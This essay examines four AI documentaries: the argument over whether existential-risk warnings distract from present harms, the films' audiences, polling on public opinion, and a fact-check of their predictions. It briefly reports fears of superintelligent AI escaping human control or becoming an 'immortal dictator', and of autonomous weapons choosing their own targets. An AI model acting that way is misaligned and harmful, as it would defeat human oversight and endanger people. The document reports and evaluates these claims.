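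In October 2016, nine months after Herzog's premiere, Crawford and Calo published an article complaining mainly that fears about future AI were distracting researchers from the systems already in hospitals and courts. They wrote that thought experiments about machines ruling or destroying humanity had dominated public debate, while there were no agreed methods for assessing how existing systems affected people over time. One of their examples was a Chicago program that identified people likely to be involved in shootings. A study found that the program made those people more likely to be targeted by police but didn't reduce crime. Crawford and Calo wanted governments, foundations and companies to fund much more research of this kind.

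The same month, Baum (2016) reported that many people in AI disliked the focus on superintelligence. He quoted Crawford, who had called it "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". The objection became more common after ChatGPT appeared. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to such critics, quotes a 2023 *Nature* editorial that called stories about existential risk "fearmongering" and "not constructive".

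Paine gives 14 pages to present harms, though he leaves out the kind that Crawford and Calo meant. His speakers discuss prices, jobs, drones and fake news, but nobody explains how an algorithm might influence a judge or refuse someone a loan. Hessen Schei comes closer with her passage on biased arrest records.

One reply to the objection is that the two sets of concerns overlap. In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) argued that it is a mistake to treat them as separate. People who worry about the distant future should care about today's policies and research, which could shape what comes later. People who work on today's problems could in turn use the other group's forecasts and contingency plans.

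In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020), Prunkl and Whittlestone argued that the labels "near-term" and "long-term" cause confusion because they mix up four questions: how advanced the AI is, how far ahead its effects lie, how certain they are and how extreme they might be. An issue can be near-term on one of these and long-term on another. For example, the stored surveillance footage in *iHuman* needs only today's technology, but a government might still be using it against people decades from now. Prunkl and Whittlestone thought researchers risked neglecting such lasting effects of existing AI. Autonomous weapons, which they list among the issues people call near-term, could also kill on a very large scale.

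Their scheme also helps explain what the two sides disagree about. Someone may focus on present harms because they think advanced AI is far away, because they think nobody can usefully prepare for it yet, or because they believe people alive today should come first. Evidence of fast progress in AI would weaken only the first reason.

Overlap doesn't remove every conflict, though. Swoboda and colleagues, who are generally unsympathetic to the distraction objection, admit that cleaning bias out of training data might do nothing about existential risk. In a film the conflict is unavoidable because the running time is fixed, and the minutes Paine gives to Musk can't go to someone the police wrongly arrested.

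Swoboda and colleagues break the objection into causal claims. Talk of existential risk would have to increase hype and investment, let executives dominate policy debates, let companies steer discussion towards the future or lead politicians to legislate for the future, and those effects would have to draw attention away from present harms. They find little evidence for any of this. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment, and executives already had plenty of influence. California Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and similar problems but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks.

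This is a good answer to the claim that politicians have forgotten present harms. It is weaker against the claim that they would have done more about those harms if they had heard less about extinction, because nobody can know what Newsom would have signed in that case. Risto Uuk, one of the philosophers' co-authors, also works for the Future of Life Institute, which hosts the private dinner in Paine's film.

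### The headline experiments

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about existential risks makes people less concerned about immediate harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. A control group saw no headlines. Everyone else saw five news headlines with short introductions, which were all about existential risks, all about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or all about benefits. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style wouldn't affect the answers.

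They then asked participants how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, and in the later experiments also how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how much they would matter. The existential headlines made people slightly more worried about existential risks. Ratings of AI's capability to cause them rose by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. Concern about immediate harms did not fall consistently, and in the first experiment it rose by 0.18 points. Whatever they had read, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and thought the immediate harms were more likely.

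One exception came in the second experiment, where people who read headlines about existential risks rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so at the usual 5% threshold, three or four would seem significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect. After they corrected for this, the result narrowly missed the threshold, and in the larger third experiment the drop disappeared. The evidence is therefore fairly strong that a few headlines don't make people stop caring about present harms.

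It is less clear whether attention to superintelligence crowds out work on present harms. People in the experiments could rate both kinds of risk highly, but governments and foundations have to choose between them because they have limited money and staff. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point in an overview of the research. The experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals, but they don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulation, which were Crawford and Calo's main concern.

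Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that warnings about extinction have failed to mobilise the public for long, and that messages about jobs, relationships and mental health raise concern. They tested messages on 1,063 people. Most of the team work for campaigning or communications groups, so they have aims for their messages, but how well a message works doesn't show which risk is greater.

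### From headlines to a feature film

Reading five headlines takes a minute or two, while Paine's audience watches for more than an hour, with music, faces and famous speakers. Longer exposure may well have larger effects. *Let's Get Reel* (2026) compared ways of presenting a foreign policy scenario and found that an AI-generated video, a long text and a long text with pictures all shifted opinions more than a short text did. The video shifted opinions no more than the long text, which suggests that length may matter more than moving pictures. However, the video was not a documentary with real people, so the comparison with Paine's film is loose.

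A Harvard event in March 2026 was closer to a film in length, with about an hour of talk and questions on whether AI could cause human extinction. Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed people before and after it for *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Among the 89 who answered both times, the average estimate of the chance of extinction or a similarly severe loss of power rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. But the attendees had chosen to come, there was no control group, and Soares was also the main speaker. The survey shows that an hour can change newcomers' minds about extinction, but not whether it distracts them from other problems, because it didn't ask about present harms.

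Hoes and Gilardi showed each group only one kind of headline, to separate the effects. Paine's film gives every viewer both kinds of story, one after the other, and ends with superintelligence. Viewers might come to see a news feed as an early version of a larger problem, or they might leave thinking that fake news is trivial next to an immortal dictator. We can't tell from the experiments which reaction they had. The experiments also took place in 2024, when many people had used ChatGPT, and participants' worries about immediate harms may have been harder to shift than in 2018.

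Researchers can test the effects of a whole film. Appel and other psychologists showed some participants a full-length film with a humanoid robot in a main role and others a different film, and found that the first group came away with a clearer understanding of humanoid robots. A similar test of Paine's film could show viewers the complete film, a cut without the passages on superintelligence, or a documentary about something else. Researchers could then ask viewers, after the screening and again a month later, to divide a fixed sum between research on present harms and research on superintelligence. Viewers would have to choose between the two, which the headline experiments did not require.

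## Who saw the films, and did they change opinions?

*AlphaGo* has had about 34 million views on YouTube, far more than any recorded audience for the other three films. *Do You Trust This Computer?* had the most famous promoter, but it seems to have no published viewing figure. Nobody seems to have tested whether any of the four films changes viewers' opinions.

### Musk's free weekend

Sources disagree about where Paine's film premiered on 5 April 2018. What Not to Doc's *In Theatres* (2018) gives the Regency Village Theater in Westwood, while Digital Trends' *Documentary ‘Do You Trust This Computer?’ free to stream* (2018) gives the Monica Film Center in Santa Monica. Digital Trends probably confused the premiere with the film's regular Los Angeles run, which the Los Angeles Times lists at the Monica Film Center.

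After the premiere, the companies behind the film announced that Elon Musk would pay for people worldwide to stream it from the film's website that weekend. Musk said in the announcement, carried by BroadwayWorld, that it was "important that a lot of people see this movie". The announcement did not include how much he was paying. The offer was due to end at midnight on Saturday, but Musk tweeted on Friday morning that it would run until Sunday night. "Nothing will affect the future of humanity more than digital super-intelligence," he wrote. He had 21 million followers, according to Brown's *Elon Musk Urges People to Watch Chris Paine's A.I. Movie*.

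Musk and Paine had worked together before. Paine's *Revenge of the Electric Car* (2011) covers Musk's early years at Tesla, and Musk had publicly recommended Paine's first film about electric cars. In 2018 Musk paid to distribute *Do You Trust This Computer?*, in which he has the last speech.

Journalists mostly wrote about that speech. GeekWire called the "immortal dictator" line the film's "money quote" and described the dictator as an "evil but superintelligent computer". Digital Trends also used the line and compared the dictator to the villains of science fiction. Musk says elsewhere in the film that AI could destroy people without any malice, but these articles gave readers the opposite impression. Readers also learned little about the present harms that take up twice as much of the film. Brown did more to cover these harms, connecting the film to the Facebook data scandal and joking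 that Paine was still promoting his trailer on Facebook while Musk backed the campaign to delete it.

All three articles told readers about Neuralink, which nobody names on camera in the film. GeekWire also directed readers to Oren Etzioni, the kind of sceptic that Paine left out.

We can't work out the size of the audience from Musk's follower count. About 210,000 people started the film if one follower in a hundred clicked on the link, but only about 21,000 if one in a thousand did. Some of them didn't finish it. A user of fast.ai's forum for people learning deep learning started watching that weekend and planned to finish later, but found that the free period had ended.

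The film opened in New York on 17 August at the Cinema Village and was due to play there until 23 August, according to Johanson. A week in one cinema could not add many viewers, but it brought reviews. Rotten Tomatoes dates those in the *New York Times* and *The Hollywood Reporter* to the day of the opening. Its page for the film shows fewer than 50 ratings from ordinary viewers, a small number after a promotion on this scale, though few people who stream a free film go on to rate it.

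### Tickets, views and viewers

Magnolia Pictures released *Lo and Behold* in American cinemas on 19 August 2016 and on home video the same day, according to The Numbers, a box-office database. It opened in 39 cinemas and never played in more than 51 at once. It took $594,912 in the United States and $1,041,280 worldwide, according to The Numbers' *Movie Comparison*. This made it Magnolia's fourth most successful release of the year. The biggest, a Korean thriller, took about three times as much.

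The Numbers' *Domestic Box Office Performance for Magnolia Pictures Movies in 2016* puts the American audience for *Lo and Behold* at 68,776 tickets. This is evidently an estimate, because it equals the film's American gross divided by $8.65, the average ticket price that year. At the same price, the worldwide gross would mean about 120,000 tickets. Ticket sales are still the best evidence of completed viewings for any of the four films, since most people who pay for a seat stay to the end. But they leave out people who watched at home, which was possible from the day of release.

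Kohs's *AlphaGo* spent most of 2017 at festivals and in a few cinemas. It came to Netflix on 1 January 2018, as Business Insider's *The documentary about Google DeepMind's 'AlphaGo' algorithm is now available on Netflix* (2018) reported. Netflix published very few viewing figures in those years. On 13 March 2020 DeepMind put the whole film on its YouTube channel for free, according to a copy of the YouTube page. Let's Play Index, a site that ranks gaming videos, showed 33,968,308 views by about August 2025. The channel's full recordings of the five games against Lee Sedol had about 8.4 million views in total, roughly a quarter as many as the film.

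Writers sometimes quote a much larger number, which is the audience for the live 2016 match, not the film. Google DeepMind (2026) puts that audience at more than 200 million people, while the ROCO Films page for *AlphaGo* puts it at more than 280 million.

YouTube views also overstate how many people watched the whole film, since one person can account for several views and many people leave a 90-minute film after a few minutes. Even if only a tenth of the views were complete, that would be about 3.4 million full viewings, nearly 50 times the American cinema audience for *Lo and Behold*.

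Such totals are hard to interpret. The Express Tribune's *Inside the AI lab that made history* (2026) reports that Kohs's later film about DeepMind, *The Thinking Game*, had nearly 300 million YouTube views by January 2026, less than two months after its free release. When a video runs as an advertisement, YouTube can count a view after 30 seconds. If Google, which paid for the film, promoted it this way, the number of people who watched the whole film could be a small fraction of the total.

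According to The Express Tribune, DeepMind invited Kohs to record the AlphaGo project for its archives, and the recordings grew into a film. *AlphaGo* became the most-watched of the four films, and DeepMind now offers it free on its own channel. Paine's film was free for one weekend. Its subject probably didn't limit its audience, because *We're Not Ready for Superintelligence*, a free YouTube documentary by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, passed 10 million views, according to the charity's *New Video*.

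*iHuman* has the smallest recorded cinema audience of these films. Plex, a streaming service, lists takings of $80,105, which would be about 9,300 tickets at the 2016 American price. After its premiere in Amsterdam, the film went to other festivals, including Göteborg in Sweden and Lunenburg in Canada, but the pandemic closed most cinemas within four months of the premiere. It may have had a much larger audience on television, since the broadcasters NRK and ARTE had backed it, but neither seems to have published viewing figures. More people have probably seen the *Guardian*'s short film of the Sutskever interviews on YouTube than saw *iHuman* in a cinema.

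Schools and colleges are another audience that nobody has counted. AI4K12, an American project that helps schools teach AI, lists *AlphaGo* for high school students and older. ROCO Films licenses *Do You Trust This Computer?* for classrooms, group screenings and university streaming services. According to its screening page on Film Platform, Cape Cod Community College in Massachusetts offered Paine's film online from 20 to 22 October 2023, more than five years after Musk's weekend. ROCO Films can tell the host of an online screening how many people attended, but there is no public total. Classes may matter more than their size suggests, because a teacher can make students watch the whole film and discuss it.

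### What Americans thought in 2018

The closest thing to a baseline is a survey reported in *Artificial Intelligence* (2019) by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, political scientists at Oxford's Center for the Governance of AI. The polling company YouGov surveyed 2,000 American adults for them between 6 and 14 June 2018. More people supported developing AI (41%) than opposed it (22%), but 82% thought robots and AI needed careful management.

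They also asked about machines that could do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human. The median respondent saw a 54% chance of such machines by 2028. Asked about the effect on humanity, 26% expected it to be good and 34% expected it to be bad, including 12% who chose "extremely bad", with human extinction as a possible result.

*U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a paper from the same survey, reports that Americans thought governments and companies should carefully manage all 13 listed problems. They ranked surveillance, fake content online, cyberattacks and data privacy highest. Paine's film deals with most of these, but newspapers had also been covering them since the Cambridge Analytica story broke in March 2018.

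This survey is a poor baseline for measuring whether the films changed opinions. It took place two months after Musk's free weekend, when *AlphaGo* had been on Netflix for five months and *Lo and Behold* had been out for nearly two years. Brookings, a Washington research institute, surveyed 1,535 internet users from 9 to 11 May 2018, also after the free weekend. A baseline for Paine's film would have to come from before April 2018.

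Zhang and Dafoe mention some limited earlier evidence, a trial survey from July 2017, in *High-level machine intelligence*, a chapter of their Center for the Governance of AI report. The trial used a different definition and an online sample that didn't represent the country, but people's forecasts were similar. Many Americans therefore seem to have expected human-level machines soon, nine months before the speakers in Paine's film told viewers to expect them.

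### What changed by 2026

Several polls from 2026 suggest a more worried public. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 3,488 adults from 22 to 28 June, with a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points. Pew has asked since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more excited or more concerned:

| Survey | More concerned | More excited |
|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 18% |
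| December 2022 | 38% | 15% |
| August 2023 | 52% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 9% |

Most of the others said they were equally concerned and excited. When YouGov (2026) let 1,099 people choose any words that described their feelings about advances in AI, 54% chose "cautious" and 47% "concerned".

In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) reported a poll of 3,008 registered voters from late May and early June. In the poll, 27% said AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but didn't name AI. They made up more than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely, so fear of a catastrophe evidently doesn't make AI a political priority by itself.

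Worry has probably grown since 2018, but we can't tell by how much from comparing this 27% with that year's 12%, because the two surveys differed. Zhang and Dafoe asked people which outcome they expected, from extremely good to extremely bad, while Jain's poll asked only whether extinction was likely. The earlier survey also asked about a specific kind of machine, and its sample included people who weren't registered to vote.

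People still worry more about present harms than about human extinction. In YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*, 41% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that some technology would end the human race, but 84% were concerned about misinformation and 83% about privacy. Respondents in 2018 had similar priorities.

### Why the films can't take the credit

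All four films had been out for at least a year and a half when Pew ran its first survey, in 2021. Concern rose by only one percentage point over the next 13 months. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, less than two weeks before the second survey began, and by the following August concern had risen another 14 points. In between, there were months of news about chatbots, an open letter in favour of a pause in AI development, and a statement on the risk of extinction from AI signed by the heads of the leading laboratories. Nothing happened to the four films in 2023 that could explain the increase.

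The films could have made people more worried before 2021, but a survey of this kind probably would not have detected it. Pew's margin of error was 1.8 points, equivalent to nearly five million of the roughly 265 million adults in the United States. If two million of them had watched Paine's film, which is a generous guess, and it had made one in ten of those viewers more concerned than excited, the national figure would have risen by less than a tenth of a point.

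Opinion also changes for other reasons. Gallup (2026) found that Americans had become less positive about AI after two years of improving attitudes, and that the shift was largest among young adults. Newer films make the effect of the earlier ones even harder to isolate. *The AI Doc* reached Netflix in September 2026, and the Center for Humane Technology, the campaign group whose co-founder Tristan Harris appears in it, wrote in *The AI Doc is Now on Netflix + All Major Streaming Platforms* (2026) that "hundreds of millions of people" could now see it. That figure counts people with access to the film and may be many times the number who will watch it.

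### Experiments on viewers

The studies closest to these films used news clips. The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to raise public awareness of existential risks, ran tests in December 2022 and April 2023. In the second, it showed each of seven groups of 50 Americans a different video or article about AI risk. Before and after, participants listed three events that could cause human extinction within a century, estimated the chance that AI would do so, and rated their concern from 0 to 10.

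One of the clips was a CNN interview with Stuart Russell, who also appears in Paine's film. After watching it, 48% of viewers put AI on their list for the first time or ranked it higher. Their average estimate of the chance of extinction rose by about nine percentage points, and their concern rose by 1.5 points. Across all seven items, estimates rose by 4 to 11 percentage points and concern by 0.7 to 1.5 points.

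The first round, with 500 American and Dutch participants, included a video of Musk's warnings. On average, their estimates rose from 13.5% to 20.3%, and videos had a larger effect than articles. Longer videos also tended to be slightly more effective, which might mean a feature film would work well, but the group said documentaries still needed study.

These are large changes for a few minutes' viewing, but there are good reasons to distrust them. There was no control group. People who answer a question about AI and extinction before and after watching a clip on the subject can easily guess which answer the researchers hope for. Nobody checked whether the effect lasted even a week. The groups were also too small to rank the clips reliably, since the best item's 52% and Russell's 48% differ by two people.

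Before watching anything, 12.3% of participants in April 2023 listed AI among their three events without prompting, up from 6.9% in December 2022. (The group calls this growth of 178%, but it is 78%.) ChatGPT and the news about it caused this rise within a few months.

People who know the subject well are harder to persuade. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), AI experts became slightly more concerned on average after reading texts about AI safety, but the change could have been due to chance. They liked an extract from Russell best. Unlike the newcomers, none of the self-described experts at the Harvard talk on extinction that Kestin and Soares surveyed raised their estimate, and a fifth lowered it. If films work in the same way, Paine's brief explanations may have affected the viewers who knew least, while people who already followed the debate would have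 learned little, as the Los Angeles Times warned.

Psychologists have tested a documentary on another subject more rigorously. *A Randomized Controlled Study on the Effects of a Documentary* assigned students by coin toss to watch either a 90-minute documentary about pain or a neutral one of the same length. Both groups answered the same questions about empathy and older people before and after watching. Because the groups were random, any difference between them beyond chance should come from the film, and the neutral group shows how much answers shift just because people answer twice.

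The average could still be misleading, because opposite changes in opinion can cancel out. Kubrak (2020), in *Impact of Films*, asked young Russians to rate elderly people on 25 scales before and after a film chosen to improve their attitudes. Postgraduates became more positive, but undergraduates, who had started with some negative views, became more negative. *AlphaGo* may divide its audience in a similar way, as with the student reviewer who warmed to AI and the Go player who turned against DeepMind.

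## Which of the films' warnings and predictions have held up?

The people in these films predicted AI's capabilities more accurately than when those capabilities would arrive or what would happen to jobs. Several of the facts they cited were wrong or misleading, most of them in *Do You Trust This Computer?*, which makes far more checkable statements than the other three films. Real cases, though on a small scale, now support that film's main warning that a machine can do harm without malice.

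The table gives verdicts as of December 2026. Forecast periods for Paine's film start at its premiere in April 2018 because the dialogue list doesn't date the interviews.

| Film | Speaker | Statement | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Do You Trust This Computer?* | Elon Musk | "We have five years" | Wrong if he meant superintelligence, otherwise too vague to test |
| *Do You Trust This Computer?* | Elon Musk | Superintelligence will come in his lifetime | Too early to say |
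| *Do You Trust This Computer?* | David Ferrucci | A machine will learn to understand within three to five years | Right, if we judge understanding by results |
| *Do You Trust This Computer?* | James Barrat | Four million drivers will soon be unemployed | Wrong |
| *Do You Trust This Computer?* | Andrew Ng | A 40-year career of only reading scans could be difficult | Too early to say |
| *Do You Trust This Computer?* | Stuart Russell | Weapons that choose their own targets are an easy step away | Right |
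| *Do You Trust This Computer?* | Stuart Russell | One person could use them to kill large numbers of people | Too early to say |
| *iHuman* | Hao Li | Deepfakes could get out of control | Right |
| *iHuman* | Probably Ben Wizner | The authorities can "hit rewind" on anyone's life | Right |
| *Lo and Behold* | Brain researchers | People will "tweet" their thoughts | Right for a few patients |
| *Do You Trust This Computer?* | Jonathan Nolan | Cambridge Analytica allegedly pushed through Brexit and Trump's election | Wrong on Brexit, unproven on Trump |
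| *Do You Trust This Computer?* | Jerry Kaplan | The flash crash cost a trillion dollars in minutes | Right but incomplete |
| *Do You Trust This Computer?* | Sean Gourley | A $500 AI beats the best pilots | Misleading |
| *Do You Trust This Computer?* | Elon Musk | DeepMind's AI has administrator-level access to Google's servers | Probably wrong |
| *Do You Trust This Computer?* | Elon Musk | AI can destroy humanity without malice | Right about the lack of malice, too early to say about the scale |

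### Superintelligence and understanding

Musk's "We have five years" was wrong if he meant until superintelligence arrives. In April 2023 the best public model was GPT-4, released the month before, and it still made elementary mistakes. If he meant five years to prepare, nobody can test the remark until superintelligence exists. In a 2026 interview transcribed on Cockatoo, he again says "around five years", this time for AI that exceeds the sum of human intelligence. That moves his deadline from 2023 to 2031, although the new one may be for something harder.

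His forecast of superintelligence in his lifetime looks much less eccentric than it did. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, unless developers deliberately slow down. Their main evidence is an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI models, that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to. METR guessed that AI accounts for roughly 80% of the acceleration.

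These forecasts can change quickly, however. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that progress on measurable tasks was running at about 65% of the pace the group had predicted. In August, even the most aggressive version of the group's model gave less than a 4% chance of the acceleration that the group now thinks had happened by November. A model that was so wrong over three months could be wrong in the other direction over the next year. Musk's "one hundred percent" was unjustified in any case, because a war, a ban or an early death could have proved it wrong.

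Eric Horvitz guessed that machines would be beyond human control in about 65 years, or around 2083. It is also too early to judge that guess, but the timeline now looks slow.

Ferrucci expected a system that could learn by itself "how to build understanding" to arrive between 2021 and 2023. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Scott Phoenix, another of Paine's speakers, complains that Watson didn't know that water makes things wet. The chatbots of 2023 could explain this and say what would happen if someone spilled a glass of water over a laptop. By that simple test, Ferrucci's prediction came true on time.

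Ferrucci was less right about how it would happen. OpenAI began training ChatGPT by having a network predict the next word in enormous amounts of text, which is much the kind of word-tracking he had criticised. He also thought the machine would work "not unlike" a human mind. People still dispute that, and Ilya Sutskever's complaint that models generalise much worse than people counts against it.

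### Drivers and radiologists

Barrat says of America's professional drivers, "They're unemployed soon." Sebastian Thrun, who led Google's self-driving car project, also expects driverless cars to replace all Uber and Lyft drivers. More than eight years later, most drivers still have their jobs. Driverless taxis carry paying passengers in several American cities, but operators have to buy the cars, prepare for each new city and get permission to work there. Driverless lorries are further behind, and the number of heavy lorry drivers in the United States rose from about two million in 2018 to about 2.2 million in 2024. "Soon" is vague, but viewers would hardly have taken it to mean a decade or more. Thrun gives no date, so he may still turn out to be right.

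Barrat's other examples were weaker. He says the factory robot Baxter "can do almost anything we can do with our hands", but its maker, Rethink Robotics, sold too few robots and closed in October 2018, six months after the premiere. He also says seven million Americans do data entry. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted fewer than 200,000 data entry keyers that year, so he may have meant office clerks in general.

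Ng says only that a 40-year career in radiology "just reading images" could be a challenge for new graduates. The deep learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton went much further in 2016, saying that people should stop training radiologists because software would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Deena Mousa reported in the magazine *Works in Progress* in 2025 that American hospitals were offering a record number of radiology training places and that radiologists earned $520,000 a year on average. She cited a study in which radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images.

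In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, the software cut the work of reading mammograms by 44% and helped radiologists find 29% more cancers. So far it has made radiologists more productive without making them unnecessary, which is consistent with what Ng said. A radiologist who graduated in 2018 would finish a 40-year career in 2058, so most of the period his remark covers is still ahead.

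### Weapons, fakes and surveillance

Russell calls it "a very easy step" from remotely piloted drones to ones that choose their own targets. Engineers have since taken most of that step. A UN panel reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had attacked retreating fighters with Turkish Kargu-2 drones, which could attack without a link to an operator. The panel didn't establish whether a drone had chosen a target by itself. In Ukraine, both sides use drones with software that keeps following a target after jamming cuts off the pilot. A person has usually picked the target first, so most of these drones don't count as autonomous weapons. However, one Ukrainian developer said in 2023 that its drones had carried out attacks without a human decision.

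Russell's larger fear, of one person attacking a whole population and of battlefields where people survive only seconds, hasn't come true. Drones now cause a large share of the casualties in Ukraine, and soldiers near the front can hardly move in the open. But human pilots still fly most of the drones, and an army that needs a pilot for each one can't launch a million at once. Russell expected software to remove that limit, and the war has given both sides a strong reason to develop such software.

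Sean Gourley's claim that the US defense secretary had ruled out autonomous weapons was less accurate. The Pentagon's 2012 directive, updated in 2023, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force and a senior review of some weapons, but it doesn't ban autonomous weapons. The main UN treaty talks work by consensus, so any country that builds such weapons can block a treaty.

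Hao Li's warning in *iHuman* about deepfakes in "the wrong hands" came true quickly. In 2024 the engineering firm Arup lost about $25 million after an employee in Hong Kong joined a video call in which the other participants were fake versions of his colleagues. Women were already the most common victims when the film opened. In September 2019 the research company Deeptrace found nearly 15,000 deepfake videos online, 96% of them pornographic. The danger grew partly because fakes became easier to make. Li's method needed footage of two people, but newer software can work from a single photograph.

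*iHuman*'s warning about a "surveillance time machine" was borne out within two months. In January 2020 the *New York Times* revealed that Clearview AI had collected about three billion photographs from websites, which police could search to identify a stranger from one picture. AI can now also help analyze surveillance data. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists surveillance as one of seven areas in which people tried to misuse its Claude models between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic stopped the operations it found, but it can't see what people do with models they run on their own computers. Michal Kosinski's claim in the film that we are entering a "Post-Privacy Age" is too vague to test.

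The brain researchers' predictions in *Lo and Behold* have held up surprisingly well. In December 2021 Philip O'Keefe, an Australian with motor neurone disease, used a brain implant to post a message on Twitter. He selected letters on a screen, though, so the implant didn't read a sentence from his mind.

### Cambridge Analytica

In Paine's film, Nolan says that Cambridge Analytica allegedly used AI to bring about both Brexit and Donald Trump's victory, with software from "a professor at Stanford". After a three-year investigation, Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO, 2020), found in its final letter to Parliament that the company had taken no part in the referendum campaign beyond some early enquiries about data from UKIP, a party that wanted to leave the European Union. The company bought its Facebook data from Aleksandr Kogan, an academic at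 Cambridge, not from Kosinski at Stanford. That data covered American voters, so campaigners couldn't have used it on British ones.

Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2020) objected to how newspapers reported this. It pointed out that the letter was limited in scope, and that well-informed critics had never accused Cambridge Analytica of working with the Leave campaigns. But Paine's film did suggest that they worked together, because Nolan calls Brexit "another supposed client".

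The American case is harder to settle. The ICO suspected that campaigners had used some of the data in 2016 but couldn't establish which data or where. Its investigators reviewed 700 terabytes of material and found that the company had mostly used standard, freely available software. The company's predictions had some success with people whose data had trained the models, but were probably much less accurate for anyone else. Some of its staff doubted its public claims.

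Paine also shows the company's head, Alexander Nix, boasting of four or five thousand data points on every American adult. The ICO thought a similar claim in the company's marketing was probably exaggerated. The most detailed national data set the ICO listed had 3,000 data points on each of 100 million people, and the list of Facebook likes covered only 30 million.

Even an accurate profile helps a campaign only if tailored messages work better than general ones. The evidence on this is mixed, as *Can Language Models Recognize Convincing Arguments?* (2024) notes. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) summarises a study by Hackenburg and Margetts in which GPT-4's messages were persuasive, but tailored versions weren't necessarily more effective than good general ones.

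A conversation may be more persuasive. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), people who discussed a topic with a chatbot were 3.5 percentage points more likely than others to end up on its side. The effect was large when researchers had told the chatbot to argue a position, but they found no effect when it simply discussed the topic. Hannes Grassegger's description of "real-time management of a population" exaggerates what Cambridge Analytica could do, but it comes closer to describing a chatbot that adjusts its argument to each reply.

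None of this proves that the company had no effect in 2016. Nolan rightly says that elections are decided at the margin, and Trump won the three decisive states by fewer than 80,000 votes in total. But with a margin that small, almost anything that swayed a few voters could have changed the result.

Tim Urban's claim that AI produced "lots of fake news" for the 2016 election was premature. People wrote the stories, and Facebook's software helped spread them. Today a campaign could use software to write such stories.

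### The flash crash

Kaplan is right that about a trillion dollars disappeared within minutes in May 2010, but nobody in the film mentions that most of it soon came back. According to WatersTechnology's *Flash Crash One Year Later*, the Dow Jones index fell by almost 1,000 points and had recovered most of its losses by 3:07 p.m. It closed 348 points down on a day when investors were already selling because of the European debt crisis.

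Federal regulators reported that one large investor's automated sale of futures contracts had set off the crash, according to CNNMoney (2010). But Chilton (2010), a commissioner at one of the two agencies behind the report, wrote in *Crash Cart* that there was "no one culprit", because buyers were already scarce when the sale of 75,000 contracts began.

WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* explains that the selling program was set to sell at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price, even though its owner presumably cared about price. If 10,000 contracts had changed hands in the last minute, it would sell 900 in the next. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of these contracts and passed them back and forth. That raised the volume, so the program sold even faster into a falling market.

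The rule was a misspecified objective in a program with little or no intelligence. Kaplan's remark that computers relentlessly pursue their goals therefore fits the crash better than it seems to in the film, where he doesn't describe the rule. Justin Wisz is also partly right that algorithms responded to algorithms. But *The Flash Crash* found that high-frequency traders hadn't caused the crash and had traded in the same way on the three days before it.

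Nolan says no regulator could adapt fast enough to prevent disasters in finance. In this case, though, the futures exchange had already installed an automatic safeguard that didn't rely on people reacting in milliseconds. It paused trading for five seconds, and prices then began to recover. Regulators later introduced similar pauses for individual shares.

### The $500 pilot and the Trojan Horse

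Gourley contrasts the $400 billion F-35 fighter programme with "a $500 dollar AI designed by a couple of graduate students" that beats the best human pilots. He evidently meant ALPHA, a program from Psibernetix, a small company whose founder had recently finished a doctorate at the University of Cincinnati. It repeatedly beat Gene Lee, a retired Air Force colonel and experienced instructor, in simulated combat. The $500 was the price of a computer that could run ALPHA, not the cost of developing it, and the $400 billion was for more than 2,000 real aircraft. Beating one retired officer in a simulator also doesn't show that a program can beat the best pilots in the air.

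Gourley's claim has become more reasonable since. In 2020 a program from Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in a simulator. In 2023 AI flew a modified F-16, with safety pilots on board, in practice dogfights against an F-16 flown by a human, though the Air Force didn't say who won.

Musk's claim about DeepMind's access to Google's servers doesn't match what the companies have published. DeepMind announced in 2016 that its software had reduced the energy needed to cool Google's data centres by up to 40%. At that stage the software recommended settings and Google's staff applied them. The companies didn't announce that the software was controlling the cooling directly until August 2018, four months after the premiere. They had set safety limits, and operators could take over at any time. Outsiders can't inspect Google's permissions, so Musk could have known something that the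 companies never made public.

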